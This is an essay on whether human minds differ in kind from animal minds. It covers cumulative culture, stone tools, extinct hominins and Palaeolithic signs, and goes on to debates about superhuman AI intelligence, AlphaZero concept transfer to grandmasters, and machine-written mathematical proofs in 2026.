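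Homing pigeons come closer to accumulating improvements across generations. Researchers had pairs of pigeons fly home repeatedly and kept replacing the more experienced bird with a new one. Over several "generations", the routes became more efficient than those of pigeons that flew alone or always with the same partner. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* found the same kind of improvement in simulated navigators that lacked sophisticated communication or thought.

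Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that other animals have cumulative culture too, and that human culture is special because it is open-ended. An animal's route home can improve only until it is a straight line. But people who learned to make fire to keep warm could later use it to harden spears, bake pots and smelt metal, and each of these uses raised new problems to solve.

This reply accounts for the animal experiments but doesn't explain why human culture is open-ended. One possible explanation is the ability to nest one goal inside another, as when someone makes a tool in order to make a second tool. That leads back to the dispute over whether nesting is a separate ability or only takes more memory. Alternatively, culture may need no special ability to become open-ended, only enough techniques to combine. With 5 techniques there are 10 possible pairs, and with 100 there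 are 4,950. If even a small share of pairs are useful, a culture with few techniques may stall while one with many keeps growing.

Reasoning may also matter less than it seems. In some of the laboratory studies, groups of people improved a device over several generations just by copying the versions that did best, without understanding why they worked better.

### When cumulative culture began

Stone tools are the best evidence for dating the ratchet, because wood and hide rarely survive. Many early ones belong to a tradition called the Oldowan, in which people struck sharp flakes from a stone. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates statistically that the Oldowan began 3.15 to 3.44 million years ago, and that hominins may have been making flakes of some kind by 3.89 million years ago. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues,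 2025) found no gap in the African Oldowan long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the skill. They may have passed it on without a break, but the record would look much the same if the skill was easy to reinvent.

The later Acheulean tradition, best known for its hand axes, eventually required more planning. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) describes striking an Oldowan flake as a task with four nested levels of action. Striking a late Acheulean flake involves six, because the toolmaker first has to prepare the surface that the hammer will hit.

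*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture in the late Acheulean, roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. By then, hominins were also fixing stone points to wooden shafts, sometimes with adhesives. Experiments suggest that people today find it difficult or impossible to learn to make many of these tools alone or just by watching others.

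These dates are a problem for the cultural loop. Brain growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago, and by 750,000 years ago brains had already roughly doubled in size. If cumulative culture began only then, it can't have caused that growth. Perhaps hominins were improving perishable things such as digging sticks and carrying bags much earlier. Or the loop may have begun with simple skills that a clever individual could have invented, but that most never did. The simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues allows for a third possibility, in which brains first grew because they helped individuals solve problems alone, and culture became the main driver later.

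### What started the loop

Something must have made hominins better at learning from each other than other apes were. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists several inherited abilities that may have improved copying early on, including attending to the same thing as somebody else, understanding what others think, tolerating others nearby, and language. The social skills in which toddlers outscored apes on the test battery would fit on this list.

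These candidates differ in how much evolutionary change they require. Tolerance requires very little, because the young see more of each technique if working adults let them sit close by, and they need no new kind of reasoning. A language with grammar requires much more, and it may have come late, as a product of the loop that it then sped up.

Culture therefore requires some inherited difference, but that difference could have been small at first. Apes raised among people don't become like human children, which shows that the inherited difference is substantial today, but not that it was substantial at the start. If accumulated skills have favoured better learners for even 750,000 years, selection has had about 30,000 generations to widen the difference, and modern children are born with the resulting brain.

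Penn and colleagues could accept most of this and still defend a difference in kind. They could argue that accurate copying depends on seeing how a demonstration applies to a new case, which requires reasoning about roles. Their proposed test with buttons and bolts would test for this ability by requiring an animal to apply to one box what it saw someone do to another. The bumblebees show that an animal can copy a technique without passing such a test, but they only copied it on the same kind of box.

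## How extinction makes the gap look wider

Many kinds of hominin lived after the split from chimpanzees, but only humans are still alive. Experiments on the human mind can therefore compare humans only with other living species, and not with the extinct hominins that would be most worth testing.

The extinction of intermediate species widens the gap between humans and the next species, but it doesn't add to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Suppose that on some scale of mental ability chimpanzees score 0, humans score 100, and four extinct hominins scored 20, 40, 60 and 80. While all six species lived, humans were 20 points from their nearest neighbour. Once the four died out, the nearest was 100 points away, although neither humans nor chimpanzees had changed.

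In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a commentary on Penn and colleagues, Suddendorf calls the extinction of our close relatives "the real reason" for the apparent break between human and animal minds. (An autapomorphy is a trait that sets a species apart from even its closest relatives.) He notes that the gap was much smaller 40,000 years ago, when humans shared the planet with Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*. Newer dates for *H. floresiensis* move that to about 50,000 years ago, still within the last 1 per cent of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The gap may widen again if the great apes die out, leaving our descendants with only monkeys for comparison. Nobody knows why the other hominins disappeared, and Suddendorf does not rule out that our own species played a part.

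In *Darwin's triumph*, their response to the commentaries, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) limit their claim to species alive today, so they can accept most of this. They list Darwin's "Extinction of less-improved forms" among the processes that make living species so different. They also quote his view that some early human ancestor must have had greater mental powers than any living ape before even the crudest speech was possible. That ancestor would be one of the missing intermediates.

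They also suggest that reasoning about roles is so rare because other animals' nervous systems are stuck in "local minima", arrangements that are disadvantageous to leave even if a very different one would be better. This would explain why no crow or dolphin reasons as people do, which the extinction of a few hominin species cannot explain. But it makes the human case harder to explain, because selection must somehow have moved hominins out of the same minimum through steps that were each beneficial.

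Suddendorf's argument also depends on how capable each extinct species was. If the four had scored 2, 5, 90 and 95 instead, a large gap would remain between the second and third even if all of them had survived.

### Ring species

A ring species is a chain of populations spread around a barrier such as a mountain range or an ocean. Neighbouring populations interbreed, but the two at the ends of the chain do not interbreed where they meet. In *Gaps in the Mind*, Dawkins (1993) gives the example of the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull, which anyone can tell apart in Britain. Going west from Britain through North America and Siberia, herring gulls change gradually until, back in Europe, they have become lesser black-backed gulls. If the American and Siberian birds died, only two clearly separate species would remain. Dawkins argues that any two related species are potentially a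 ring species, but that the intermediates have usually died out.

The gulls have turned out to be a poor example. In the biologist Ernst Mayr's original account, as Naish (2006) describes it, gulls from around the Aral and Caspian seas moved north to the Arctic and spread west and east, until the eastern branch crossed the Atlantic and met the western one in Europe. In "The herring gull complex is not a ring species" (2004), Dorit Liebers and colleagues concluded from the birds' DNA that the American gulls had never made that last crossing. *Ensatina* salamanders, which live in the mountains around California's Central Valley, are a better example, though some of their populations probably spent long periods apart. The general point doesn't depend on the gulls, because parents and children link every species to its relatives in the same way.

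### Why there was no first human

Dawkins imagines a woman on the coast of Somalia holding her mother's hand. Her mother holds the grandmother's hand, and so on inland. At one yard per person, the line reaches the ancestor we share with chimpanzees in under 300 miles. That ancestor holds a second daughter with her other hand, and this daughter begins a line back to the coast that ends with a living chimpanzee. Someone walking along both lines would never find a mother and daughter who differed more than mothers and daughters usually do.

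His figure of half a million generations in 5 to 7 million years would mean that mothers gave birth at an average age of 10 to 14. With a more realistic quarter of a million generations, the line would stretch only about 140 miles.

Each generation in a lineage could have interbred with the one before, even if the last could not have interbred with the first. A lawyer once told Dawkins that one species could not turn into another, because some mother would have to belong to the old species and her child to the new one. Members of different species can't interbreed, the lawyer said, yet no child is so different from its parents that it couldn't breed with their kind. The lawyer wrongly assumed that every individual belongs to exactly one species. Species names work well for living animals because the intermediate animals that would be hard to classify are dead.

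For the same reason, there was no first human. Anyone who proposes a candidate has to explain why her mother, who would have been very similar to her, was not human too. There could still have been a first individual with a particular trait, such as Merge, if Berwick and Chomsky are right about it. But that individual would have resembled her mother in nearly every other way, and she would be the first human only if we defined "human" as having Merge.

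Dawkins uses the argument mainly to criticise a morality that ranks every human above every ape. He thinks that a single surviving group of *Australopithecus* would make it unclear how to apply this ranking, and that ethics should not depend on which species happened to survive.

The argument shows that no line along the chain is sharp, but the ends may still differ in kind, as with the heated water. In a true ring species, for example, neighbouring populations interbreed all the way round, but the two at the ends do not interbreed with each other. Dawkins compares species to height. If asked whether a woman of five feet nine is tall, he would say that her height already tells you what you need to know. That answer works because height is a single quantity, but if Penn's group is right, no single quantity describes the difference between a chimpanzee's reasoning and a person's.

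### What Neanderthals and Denisovans left behind

The best evidence about the minds of our extinct relatives comes from Neanderthals, who lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago, and Denisovans, an Asian group that geneticists first recognised in 2010 from a finger bone found in a Siberian cave. Both belonged to a side branch that separated from our line roughly 600,000 years ago. That is only about a tenth of the way back to our split from chimpanzees, so even complete knowledge of their minds would leave most of the gap unfilled.

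*Homo sapiens* had children with both Neanderthals and Denisovans. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry 1 to 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, and some people in New Guinea and the Philippines carry several per cent Denisovan DNA. In 2018, Viviane Slon, Svante Pääbo and colleagues described a bone fragment from a girl with a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father.

For this DNA to reach people today, some children with one Neanderthal parent must have grown up among *Homo sapiens* and raised children there. That would have been difficult for anyone who could not learn the group's skills and way of communicating. However, these children's abilities may have differed from those of children with two Neanderthal parents. People living now also have almost no Neanderthal DNA in some long stretches of the genome, including one around *FOXP2*, a gene that affects speech. Selection may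 have removed it, though not necessarily because of its effects on the brain.

Objects give more direct evidence of behaviour, but archaeologists disagree about nearly all of them. At Pech-de-l'Azé in France, Neanderthals collected and ground manganese dioxide, a black mineral they may have used to paint their skin. Peter Heyes and colleagues showed in 2016 that the powder makes wood catch fire at a lower temperature, so Neanderthals may have used it to light fires. In 2018, Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated mineral crusts over red markings in three Spanish caves to more than 64,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens* is thought to have reached Spain. Critics replied that water can wash uranium out of such crusts and make them seem older than they are.

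Burials are just as disputed. A nearly complete Neanderthal skeleton from La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France lay in a pit that was either dug by other Neanderthals or formed naturally. Researchers once took pollen around a skeleton in Shanidar Cave, in Iraq, as evidence of a funeral with flowers, but burrowing rodents or nesting bees could have carried the pollen in. Even an undisputed grave would show only that the mourners cared for the dead, or at least wanted to keep scavengers away, and not what they believed.

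Neanderthals also hafted tools, fixing stone to a handle, sometimes with tar from birch bark. Making the tar seemed to require careful control of heat until Patrick Schmidt and colleagues found in 2019 that it collects on a stone beside burning bark. But in 2023, Schmidt's group found that two pieces of tar from Königsaue in Germany chemically matched tar made underground with little air. That method takes several planned steps and is unlikely to happen by accident.

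Extinct human species also appear to have left marks, which may record something or may only be decorative. In *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, Bentz and Dutkiewicz (2026) mention regular cuts on raven and hyena bones that Neanderthals may have used to record numbers. A deer bone from the Einhornhöhle cave in Germany, about 51,000 years old, has a pattern of chevrons. Its maker may have invented the pattern or learned the habit from *Homo sapiens*, whom Neanderthals had probably met by then. A zigzag on a shell from Java, where *Homo erectus* lived, is more than 400,000 years old.

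The sceptics need a different explanation for each kind of object, and archaeologists have often accepted pigment as a sign of symbolic thought when *Homo sapiens* used it. A fair standard would credit either Neanderthals with more symbolic thought or early *Homo sapiens* with less. The tar is good evidence that Neanderthals could plan and pass on a method with several steps. But no known Neanderthal object shows whether its maker could compare relations by their roles, so these finds support the idea of intermediate minds without showing what those minds lacked.

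### Whether modern behaviour arrived suddenly

*Homo sapiens* may itself have changed late in its history. In Europe, ornaments, figurines and cave paintings become common soon after our species arrived, about 45,000 years ago. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a mutation about 50,000 years ago had altered the brain and set off a cultural revolution. Tattersall, in *An Evolutionary Framework for the Acquisition of Symbolic Cognition by Homo sapiens*, also rejects slow improvement. He argues that new behaviours came in bursts that did not coincide with changes in anatomy, and that symbolic behaviour appeared very late. He thinks brains only seem to have grown steadily because researchers sorted the fossils into species badly, though the later evidence of growth within species counts against this.

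Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued against the idea of a sudden revolution in human behavior in 2000. They found that blades, stone points, pigment, grindstones, bone tools and long-distance exchange appeared in Africa at different times and places over more than 200,000 years. In their view, the change looks sudden in Europe because people arrived there with skills that others had developed elsewhere.

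Later finds have mostly supported them. About 300,000 years ago, people at Olorgesailie in Kenya used pigments and obtained obsidian from many kilometres away. Archaeologists found shell beads at least 142,000 years old at Bizmoune Cave in Morocco, and people at Blombos Cave in South Africa had engraved geometric patterns on ochre by about 75,000 years ago. Klein's mutation would also have come too late to easily explain why all living people have the same capacity for language. Some populations in southern Africa had begun to separate from others more than 100,000 years ago, so a later mutation would have had to spread through all of them.

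The African record is also uneven, with beads and engravings appearing and then vanishing for thousands of years. This pattern is hard to explain by steady improvement in the brain or by a single change to it, but it would be unsurprising if small groups sometimes lost what they had learned. A weaker form of Tattersall's claim, that symbols came long after *Homo sapiens* anatomy, remains plausible. The oldest fossils that researchers assign to the species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, roughly twice the age of the Bizmoune beads. But earlier symbols may not have survived.

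### Signs on ivory and bone

Caves in the Swabian Jura, in south-western Germany, contain flutes, ivory animals and figures that are half human and half lion. *Homo sapiens* made them between 43,000 and 34,000 years ago. Bentz and Dutkiewicz studied more than 3,000 signs on 260 objects from these caves, mostly simple shapes such as notches, lines, dots and crosses. After they removed signs that were unclear or not in a row, 213 objects remained.

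They measured how varied each sequence was with the entropy formula that other researchers had applied to the baboons' pictures. One object has two crosses on one part, eight notches on another and four on a third. They count the two breaks between parts as signs, which makes 16 in all. Crosses and breaks each make up an eighth of the sequence and notches three quarters, so

H = 2 × (0.125 × 3) + 0.75 × 0.415 ≈ 1.06 bits per sign

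A short Basque sentence in their sample has 3.29 bits. The notched object's figure would fall to 0.59 without the breaks, so the result depends heavily on how one counts. However, they marked the breaks on clay tablets in the same way.

Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the signs, so the researchers also estimated how predictable each sequence was from what came before, how many different signs it had for its length, and how often neighbouring signs were the same. Then they trained computer programs to guess from entropy and these three measures whether a sequence came from the caves or from a later system. The later systems were modern writing and three periods of proto-cuneiform, the marks on clay from which Mesopotamian writing developed.

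| Source | Date | Median length in signs | Could the programs tell it from the cave signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swabian caves | 43,000 to 34,000 years ago | 8 | |
| Proto-cuneiform, Uruk V | 3500 to 3350 BC | 7 | generally no better than the baseline |
| Proto-cuneiform, Uruk IV | 3350 to 3200 BC | 13 | often |
| Proto-cuneiform, Uruk III | 3200 to 3000 BC | 17 | often |
| Modern writing | today | 28 | almost always |

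Bentz told CNN that the cave signs were "indistinguishable from the earliest proto-cuneiform" (Prisco, 2026, *Symbols found carved into 40,000-year-old artifacts may be precursor to writing*). But the earliest proto-cuneiform is easy to resemble, because 39 of its 47 signs are numerals and a tablet may contain little more than a row of repeated strokes. The programs used in the comparison also had no sequences known to be pure ornament, so the match can't show that the cave signs were more than ornament. Bentz and Dutkiewicz say that a statistical match is necessary but not sufficient for two systems to have had the same function. They are firm that the cave signs are not writing in the strict sense, because the signs repeat far more than any spoken language does.

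The placement of the signs is better evidence that they followed a convention. Crosses appear on tools and on animals such as mammoths and horses but never on human figures, while dots appear on humans and lions but never on tools. Some of the tools are ivory, like the figurines, so the material doesn't explain the difference. Sequences on figurines also hold about 15 per cent more information per sign than those on tools. Carvers must have taught one another these habits, but the meaning of the signs is lost. Dutkiewicz told Prisco that even if she were fairly sure what a sign meant on one object, it might mean something completely different on another.

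Bentz and Dutkiewicz connect their results to Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory, arguing that people 40,000 years ago already had the information capacity to create a system like the earliest proto-cuneiform. That is probably true, but the entropy of a sequence is a weak measure of its maker's cognitive ability. Someone choosing signs by rolling dice would produce a sequence with higher entropy than a scribe writing sentences, while a mathematician keeping a tally would produce one with almost no entropy.

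The cave signs then stayed about equally complex for roughly 10,000 years before disappearing. Proto-cuneiform became a full writing system in about 1,000 years, as a growing economy gave officials more to record. *Homo sapiens* made both, so the plainer marks Neanderthals made on bones, like Tasmania's short list of tools, may not reflect lesser cognitive ability.

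## Whether superhuman intelligence would differ from ours in kind

Dawkins's line of mothers and daughters ends with a living woman only because her descendants have not been born yet. If small changes led from ancestors who could not follow a proof to people who can write one, further small changes might produce minds whose reasoning no person could follow. This argument applies to any mind, but most of the debate is about artificial intelligence. Superhuman intelligence here means intelligence that greatly exceeds that of the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

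### The argument from continuity

The argument has three premises. First, the human mind developed from an ape's mind through small changes. Second, people now understand some things that no ape could, however long it had and however well it was taught. Third, nothing about the human level prevents further changes from having the same effect. If all three are true, a mind could exist that understands things no human ever could.

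The evidence for a gradual history is good. The claim about apes is also plausible, and it doesn't depend on Penn and colleagues being right about a separate system for roles. If an ape's working memory is too small to hold the parts of a proof together, the ape can never understand the proof, even if its memory differs from ours only in size.

The premise that the human level of intelligence is nothing special is weak. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) point out that human intelligence is high compared with other animals' but may be very limited compared with what is physically possible. They put the capacity of working memory at about 10 to 50 bits per second, and they know of no physical law against building something with far more computing power than a brain. This shows that more processing is possible, but not that it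 would bring a new kind of understanding.

The premise is hard to judge because crossing one threshold tells us very little about whether there is another. After water boils, for example, it is still steam at 200 °C, but at several thousand degrees its molecules break apart into hydrogen and oxygen. Someone who had heated it only to 200 °C might conclude that there were no more changes to come.

### How an intellect could exceed ours

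In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. He estimated that a simulated human brain running a million times faster than the original could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group or system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

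Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality), only quality has to be explained by comparison with apes. The argument for speed superintelligence is that electronic components switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. The argument for collective superintelligence is that companies and universities already do what none of their members could do alone. To explain quality superintelligence, Bostrom had to point to other animals, because a chimpanzee thinking a million times faster would presumably still not prove a theorem.

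Bostrom also noted that some people of normal general intelligence lack a particular ability, such as recognising a tune. He inferred that some human talents need specialised circuits as well as general processing power, so there may be useful talents that no human has. This inference is weaker if Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that general capacity explains nearly everything, but in that case more capacity might bring new abilities by itself.

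Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually invent the technology to create the other two, so a mind that was only faster than ours might design a better one.

### The universality claim

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a quality superintelligence is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he called people "universal explainers". DYEL's *Universal explainers* defines the term to mean that any human mind, with enough time and the right knowledge, can understand any explanation that any other human mind can. Deutsch makes the stronger claim that humans can in principle understand anything that can be understood at all. If so, another mind could be faster or hold more than ours, but it could not differ in kind. He calls the idea of beings as far above us as we are above animals "a belief in the supernatural" (quoted on the blog Psybertron).

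The distinction between the two claims matters because all humans might be able to understand one another's explanations and still share a limit none of them can exceed.

Deutsch draws an analogy with computers. An adding machine can only add, but a machine with a small set of basic operations and the ability to follow any program can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Improving such a machine makes it faster or larger but doesn't add to what it can compute. Deutsch thinks our ancestors crossed a similar threshold in their ability to explain things, and that no higher threshold exists.

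He also argues that the world can't divide neatly into a part we can explain and a part we can't. Anything in the inexplicable part would affect the rest, so our explanations of the rest would fail too. He thinks believing in such a region is no better than believing in gods who interfere with the weather. This is a reasonable warning against giving up too early. But the influence could be weak, or our explanations could be good approximations that never become complete, just as a dog predicts its owner's habits quite well without understanding why she goes to work.

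Another difficulty is that a system can be universal for one purpose and not for another. Ten digits and a place-value rule are enough to write any whole number, but no finite string of digits gives the square root of 2 exactly. Computer scientists have defined precisely what a universal computer can compute, but nobody has defined as precisely what can be explained, so it is hard to say what would make a mind universal in Deutsch's sense.

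### What is possible in principle and in practice

A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any computation one step at a time. Suppose a machine reaches a conclusion in 10^15 steps, which a large computer can do in a second or less. There are about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so at one step a second, without sleep, the person would need

10^15 / (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 32 million years

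That is about five times as long as it has been since the human and chimpanzee lines split. The person could do the calculation in principle, but nobody will ever do it.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects to David Deutsch's view that all people are equally intelligent, because two computers can both be universal and still differ enormously in speed and memory. A commenter in the discussion thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* goes further, arguing that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. Human memory is finite, so on this view there must be a ceiling on which theories we can entertain, and a limit in the amount of memory becomes a limit in kind.

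Writing is a partial answer to the objection about memory. A person who takes notes can store more than the brain holds, and this may be an important difference between humans and chimpanzees, since chimpanzees can't benefit from notes. But notes don't enlarge working memory. The learner that could hold only three items never had both halves of ABAB in mind at once, so it could have written down every letter without noticing the pattern. People work around this limit by grouping items and naming each group, so that a whole theory can take up one place in memory. Whether every possible idea can be broken into groups small enough for a human is an open question, and Deutsch's claim depends on the answer.

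Deutsch answers the figure of 32 million years well by pointing out that an explanation is much shorter than the process it explains. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas without following a single molecule, and the machine's 10^15 steps might also have an explanation that fits on a page. But if, as this reply implies, carrying out the steps isn't the same as understanding them, then the fact that people can in principle carry out any computation doesn't show that they can understand everything. Someone who worked through a chess program by hand could beat a world champion and have no idea why the moves were good.

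So the argument depends on whether everything that can be understood has an explanation short enough for a person. Mathematics gives some reason to doubt this. Suppose a formula took the length of any provable statement and gave a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then check whether a statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every statement. So whatever formula we use to calculate a limit from a statement's length, some provable statements will have no proof within that limit.

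This result applies to every finite mind, including a superhuman one, but a larger mind would get through some proofs that we could not. The result doesn't refute Deutsch, because new concepts and axioms can dramatically shorten a proof, and a long proof may have a short central idea.

Deutsch also replies that people could add memory and speed to their own brains. Perhaps they could, but if a person with an enlarged brain still counts as human for this purpose, it is less clear why a chimpanzee with an enlarged brain wouldn't count as a chimpanzee that understands proofs. Deutsch could answer that the human has the right program and the chimpanzee doesn't, but that returns to the disagreement between Penn and colleagues and Cantlon and Piantadosi.

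### Whether human understanding has limits

Several philosophers have argued that there are truths no human could understand. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel noted that someone with a permanent mental age of nine can't come to understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, he argued, relativity would still be true, although nobody could think of it. He saw no reason why more capable beings couldn't likewise understand truths that we can't.

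In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A rat's mind is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's mind is closed to things that we can grasp. McGinn thought our own minds were closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness, because we know consciousness through introspection, which reveals nothing about neurons, and the brain through our senses, which reveal only matter.

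Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond human minds. A rat, for example, can learn many mazes but not one that requires it to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky expects humans to face mysteries too, because an inborn structure that lets children learn a language quickly from little evidence must also make some other things hard or impossible to learn, much as the wings that let birds fly well leave them without hands.

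Daniel Dennett disagreed with McGinn, arguing that our situation is unlike a monkey's. Monkeys can't solve problems in physics, he said, but they can't understand the questions either, so they are never baffled. We do understand the questions that McGinn called insoluble. Dennett also stressed that people don't think with their brains alone. Language lets us build and examine an unlimited number of sentences, and writing, diagrams and instruments extend what one person can handle. Understanding can also be spread across a group, as in a large physics experiment that no single member fully understands.

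He was right that tools make the comparison with rats misleading. A medieval monk could not have understood general relativity on his own, but his descendants learn it at university with the same kind of brain. The argument about questions is less convincing. If we could not grasp a subject at all, we would not be baffled by it, because we would never have thought to ask about it. Even when we understand a question, its answer may be out of reach, since a short statement can have a very long proof. Spreading the understanding over a group also changes the claim. If no member understands the whole, it is odd to say that humans understand it in the way that one person understands why there are infinitely many primes.

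Neither side can settle the question with an example. Anyone who explains a truth shows that humans can understand it, and a problem that is unsolved now may be solved later. Machines that already outperform people at some task do allow a limited test, because researchers can try to teach people what those machines have learned.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess programs have been stronger than any person for decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read from the activity of its network, which suggests that people and machines discover some of the same things. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays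 at grandmaster strength. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers. They call the deeper representations "alien". A more ordinary explanation is that the last layers keep only the information needed to choose a move.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it had explored but rejected. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked it but could learn it from examples, and if it fit the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in games between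 grandmasters. Less than 2 per cent of the candidates met both conditions.

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

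| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing solutions | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. Because of that weakness, AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which normally loses, and still keep the advantage. The grandmasters described such ideas as "something new" and "not natural". The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

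The study is small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with such mixed results, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than it looks, though chance alone is still unlikely to explain it. The study also had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves in general, and that the second set of puzzles may have been easier.

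The result gives Deutsch's claim some support. In a few hours of study, grandmasters seem to have picked up part of AlphaZero's knowledge of chess, whereas no number of examples would teach a chimpanzee to sacrifice a queen well. But the researchers chose concepts that could be taught, so the study can't show how much of that knowledge people could never learn. They also couldn't confidently put the concepts into words, or say exactly what the puzzles for a given concept had in common. Deutsch's claim is about knowing why something works, and the grandmasters may have learned only to recognise when a certain sort of plan works.

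### Machine-written mathematics in 2026

A proof is supposed to show why something is true, so mathematics is a better test of understanding than chess. In September, OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the solution shows the equations can sometimes "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed grows without limit. Two weeks later, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that mathematicians weren't getting much out of the solution.

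OpenAI released the proof both as a paper and in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the two versions don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem. If he is right, anyone who studied the paper to learn why the checked proof works was reading a different argument.

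The sheer quantity of machine-written mathematics is now a difficulty. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, which had been given about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version.

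In the most striking case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives the length of the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read one line of Lean per second without stopping would finish in about 197 days.

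Specialists in Lean checked the code within a day. According to Torres, they confirmed that it compiles, which means the software has checked the reasoning, and that the proof doesn't exploit a bug in the checker. They also confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as the standard Lean library states it, and that this formal statement matches the one mathematicians have in mind. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99 per cent confident.

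Nobody, including Alpöge, understands the whole proof yet. He chose the general approach, and Claude supplied key steps. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that he warned in a footnote that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". The number theorist Frank Calegari concluded that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, and Maynard said that mathematicians had wanted to know why it was true.

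The Riemann hypothesis looks like the case that Dennett's argument about questions leaves out. A student can learn what it says in an afternoon, and the first verified proof is too long for anyone to read. But the proof's length doesn't show that it contains ideas people can't grasp. One number theorist told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which humans created. Alpöge himself says the code "is full of garbage" and expects most of it to prove unnecessary. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has already cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length.

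The evidence so far fits a machine that works faster and keeps track of more than people can, while using concepts that people mostly share. It can't rule out something more, because failing to understand a proof within a few weeks is very different from never being able to understand one, as is the case for an ape. A stronger sign of a difference in kind would be a result that the best mathematicians could not follow after decades of work and patient teaching, but that another machine could learn from the same lessons without working faster or having more time than they did.

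### Whether a superior mind would have higher moral standing

People generally think it worse to kill a person than a mouse, and many justify this by pointing to human mental abilities. Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that a superhuman mind wouldn't deserve more consideration than ours merely because it differed from ours as much as ours does from a mouse's. He treats personhood as a threshold. Any being that can give and respond to reasons, and so be accountable to others, has the full moral status of a person, and reasoning much better doesn't raise that status. We already apply this rule to one another, since we don't give a brilliant physicist a greater right to life than her neighbour. Figdor's *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism* describes the common view similarly: "Genius merits high admiration, but not higher moral status."

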